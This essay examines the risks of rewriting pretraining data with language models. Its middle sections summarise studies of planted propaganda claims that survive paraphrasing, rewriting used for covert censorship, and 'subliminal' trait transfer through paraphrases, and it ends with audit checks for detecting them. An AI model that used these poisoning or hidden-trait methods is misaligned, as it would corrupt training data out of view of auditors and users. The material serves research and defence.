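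Rewriting can also remove other habits of writing. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026), a model correcting an English learner's essay also cut back the writer's repeated "As we know", a way of addressing the reader rather than an error. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models favoured Standard American English even when the user wrote in African American English. C4's word filter deleted many documents in that dialect. A rewriter could keep all those documents but remove the dialect, and counting documents would not reveal the loss.

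### Planted claims that survive

Some people put slanted text on the web to influence readers or models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting removes it. They added several kinds of planted text to web documents that had passed quality filters, then used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase the documents with WRAP's Wikipedia-style prompt. They checked 257 to 310 documents for each kind of planted text.

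Rewriting usually left fluent text in place. Claims that one company or product was better than a rival remained in 65.3% of documents, and harmful answers remained in 70.0%. Artificial strings, such as random characters, remained in only 1.0% to 6.7%, depending on the type of string.

WRAP's prompt asks only for a change of style, so these rates don't show how well a rewriter would remove harmful content if told to. The planted claims were also opinions, for example that Citroën is a better brand than Renault, so the test doesn't show whether a rewriter would correct a statement it could recognise as false.

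Graf and colleagues also trained models on the planted claims in their original wording. With the largest dose of claims, a 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the promoted company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a model trained without them. Ordinary instruction tuning removed most of this bias, bringing the figures to 54.0% and 51.3%, but it removed less in smaller models.

### Why faithfulness and correction conflict

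Random characters look like noise, and a rewriter producing encyclopedia prose leaves noise out. A fluent falsehood looks like any other sentence. Suppose the forum poster had written that copper can go straight onto galvanised steel with no trouble. A faithful rewriter might produce this:

> Plumbers can join copper pipe directly to galvanised steel without a special fitting.

A rewriter can leave wrong advice uncorrected while making it read like a manual. The rewritten version may also be more likely to end up in the training data, since educational classifiers tend to give higher scores to encyclopedic writing.

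To fix a false claim, a rewriter must be allowed to contradict its source, but faithfulness measures are designed to detect contradictions. The faithfulness audit by Yu and Xiong, for example, would count a correct repair as a contradiction. A rewriter that is allowed to make corrections will also sometimes change claims that were true.

A rewriter that corrects most false claims can still make a corpus less accurate if few of the claims were false to begin with. As an invented example, suppose a rewriter corrects 80% of false claims but makes 1% of true ones false. In a corpus of 10,000 claims, 200 of them false, it would correct 160 and introduce 98 new errors, reducing the number of false claims from 200 to 138. If only 100 were false, it would correct 80 and introduce 99, raising the number from 100 to 119.

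The rewriter could instead attribute the claim, as in "the poster says that no fitting is needed". This accurately reports what the poster wrote without endorsing the advice. But if the rewriter attributed every claim this way, well-established facts would read as hearsay.

### Whose values does the rewriter use?

Correcting attitudes raises the same problem, and people agree less about the right answer. Liang and colleagues told GPT-4 to exclude content that was illegal or culturally offensive in Arabic contexts. Arabic speakers live under many governments, whose laws on criticising rulers or religion differ. The printed prompt names no country, so GPT-4 had to choose whose law and whose sense of offence to apply.

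Rewriting text to avoid controversy is not neutral. A rewriter that produces a balanced summary of an essay arguing that women should be free to travel without a guardian's permission removes the argument and presents the question as open.

Models may introduce this kind of balance without being told to. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by people who relied heavily on a language model were neutral 68.9% more often than essays by people who had no access to one. But those people chose how much to rely on the model, and it wrote much of the text instead of rewriting theirs.

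#### The censorship argument

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods work for whoever chooses the values, including censors. They discuss filtering pretraining data, not rewriting it. A model can't report what filtering kept it from learning unless someone supplies the information later. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* article reporting that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models.

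Rewriting could serve a censor better than filtering does. If a censor deletes every page about a massacre, a user may notice that the model lacks information about it. A censor who rewrites those pages can instead train the model on an approved account that seems to come from many independent authors.

Ball and Hackemann rate pretraining as the most demanding stage at which to intervene, because it requires access to the whole training process and a great deal of compute. Adding a hidden instruction to a finished chatbot takes almost no compute. A government or company that wants quick control has easier tools, although their effects are shallower.

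One reply to the argument is that leaving the web alone is also a choice. Ball and Hackemann themselves provide some evidence for this. They report that even Western models give censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has already influenced the text available for training. They also accept that probably no single model will ever be fully neutral. Developers who train on the web adopt the balance of power among the people who write there if they leave the text raw, or the filter's selection criteria if they filter it.

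No corpus is free of values, but some choices are easier to inspect than others. A reader can trace a claim in an unedited crawl to the page it came from, but an opinion added by the rewriter appears unattributed in a text on the original author's subject. Ball and Hackemann would let alignment research continue, but they want developers to release their alignment policies and data, at least to independent auditors, and they want users to have competing models to choose from. For a rewritten corpus, useful disclosure would include the exact prompt and a random sample of documents before and after rewriting.

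### Can a rewriter pass on its own traits?

Checking the content may not be enough, because a model can pick up traits that its training text never mentions. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on these numbers, another copy of the model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often.

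*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tried the same with paraphrases. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal, then asked it to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A judge model discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a keyword filter removed hints of the animal. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases the same model wrote without being told to love the animal.

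The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and the preference for eagles by 11.1. For three other animals the rise was under 4 points, and one of those rises could have been due to chance. When the sentences insulted dolphins, training on the paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the paraphrase result with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a preference for tigers.

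This makes value rewrites harder to compare with neutral ones, because the trait in these experiments came from an instruction and the two kinds of rewrite need different instructions. A rewriter told to act as an "alignment expert" might word even a harmless plumbing tip differently from one told to tidy the prose, and a model trained on the result might learn something from that wording. An effect that seemed to come from the corrected content would then come partly from the rewriter's assumed character.

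#### Does it depend on a shared origin?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that transfer requires a shared origin. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared origin isn't strictly necessary. They trained small models on numbers generated by a model that preferred a particular animal, and counted the runs in which that preference ended up stronger than in every control run.

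| Relation between the two models | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

In the table, transfer was far stronger when the two models shared an origin. A shared origin gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the other model's probabilities for every possible next token. A rewriter normally supplies only text, so the table's results are more relevant, and they are a reason to choose a rewriter from a different family than the model being trained.

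Researchers also dispute whether the effect would appear in pretraining. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights, as pretraining does, instead of a small add-on. It also weakened or vanished when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. But Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. None of these experiments involved pretraining a model from scratch on rewritten web pages. A rewriter's ordinary traits are probably weaker than an obsession with dolphins that a model is told to have, but the rewriter would express them over billions of tokens.

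### Checks on a sample

A developer can look for most of these faults by comparing a random sample of documents with their rewrites. If none of *n* pairs has a given fault, its true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, so finding none in 300 pairs suggests a rate under 1%. The last column applies each check to the encyclopedia version of the forum post, leaving aside the advertisement.

| Check | Method | Result for the forum post |
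|---|---|---|
| Facts kept | List the source's claims and look for each in the rewrite | Two of four claims kept; the story about the tradesman and the remark about immigrants are gone |
| Facts added | List the rewrite's claims and look for each in the source | Two additions: the term "galvanic corrosion" and what plumbers do |
| Viewpoints changed | Have a judge label each text's position without knowing which is the rewrite | Hostile to immigrants before, no position after |
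| Dialects and groups still present | Count dialect features and mentions of each group in both versions | Nonstandard grammar gone, and the only mention of immigrants with it |

Yu and Xiong ran the first check, and the second reverses it to catch content the rewriter invented. Neither check separates good changes from bad ones, so someone still has to read the differences and decide which ones the instruction was supposed to produce.

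When rewriting changes the viewpoints in a corpus, the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose 30 of 300 rewrites change the text's position on some issue. If the changes were random, about 15 would go each way, give or take 3. If 24 go the same way, the rewriter is shifting the corpus toward that side.

A hidden trait may be detectable in the average of a dataset even if it doesn't show up in any single pair. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied datasets from which explicit signs of a bias had been filtered out. They averaged the embeddings of a dataset's answers, subtracted those of answers from unbiased models, and looked for the topics nearest to the result. When they had a clean copy of the model that wrote the data, the nearest 20 terms included a related one for 97% of the true biases, with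 false alarms in 7% of the other cases. Without a clean copy, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method finds a topic but not whether the text favours or opposes it, and it was tested only on datasets that were biased throughout. A developer could use it to compare the same rewriter's output under the value instruction and the neutral one.

Dialects and small groups need a larger sample of their own, because 300 random web pages may include hardly any Nigerian English. The developer should report losses for each group separately. Speakers of the dialect should read some of the pairs, because a judge model biased toward standard English could score the loss of a dialect as an improvement.
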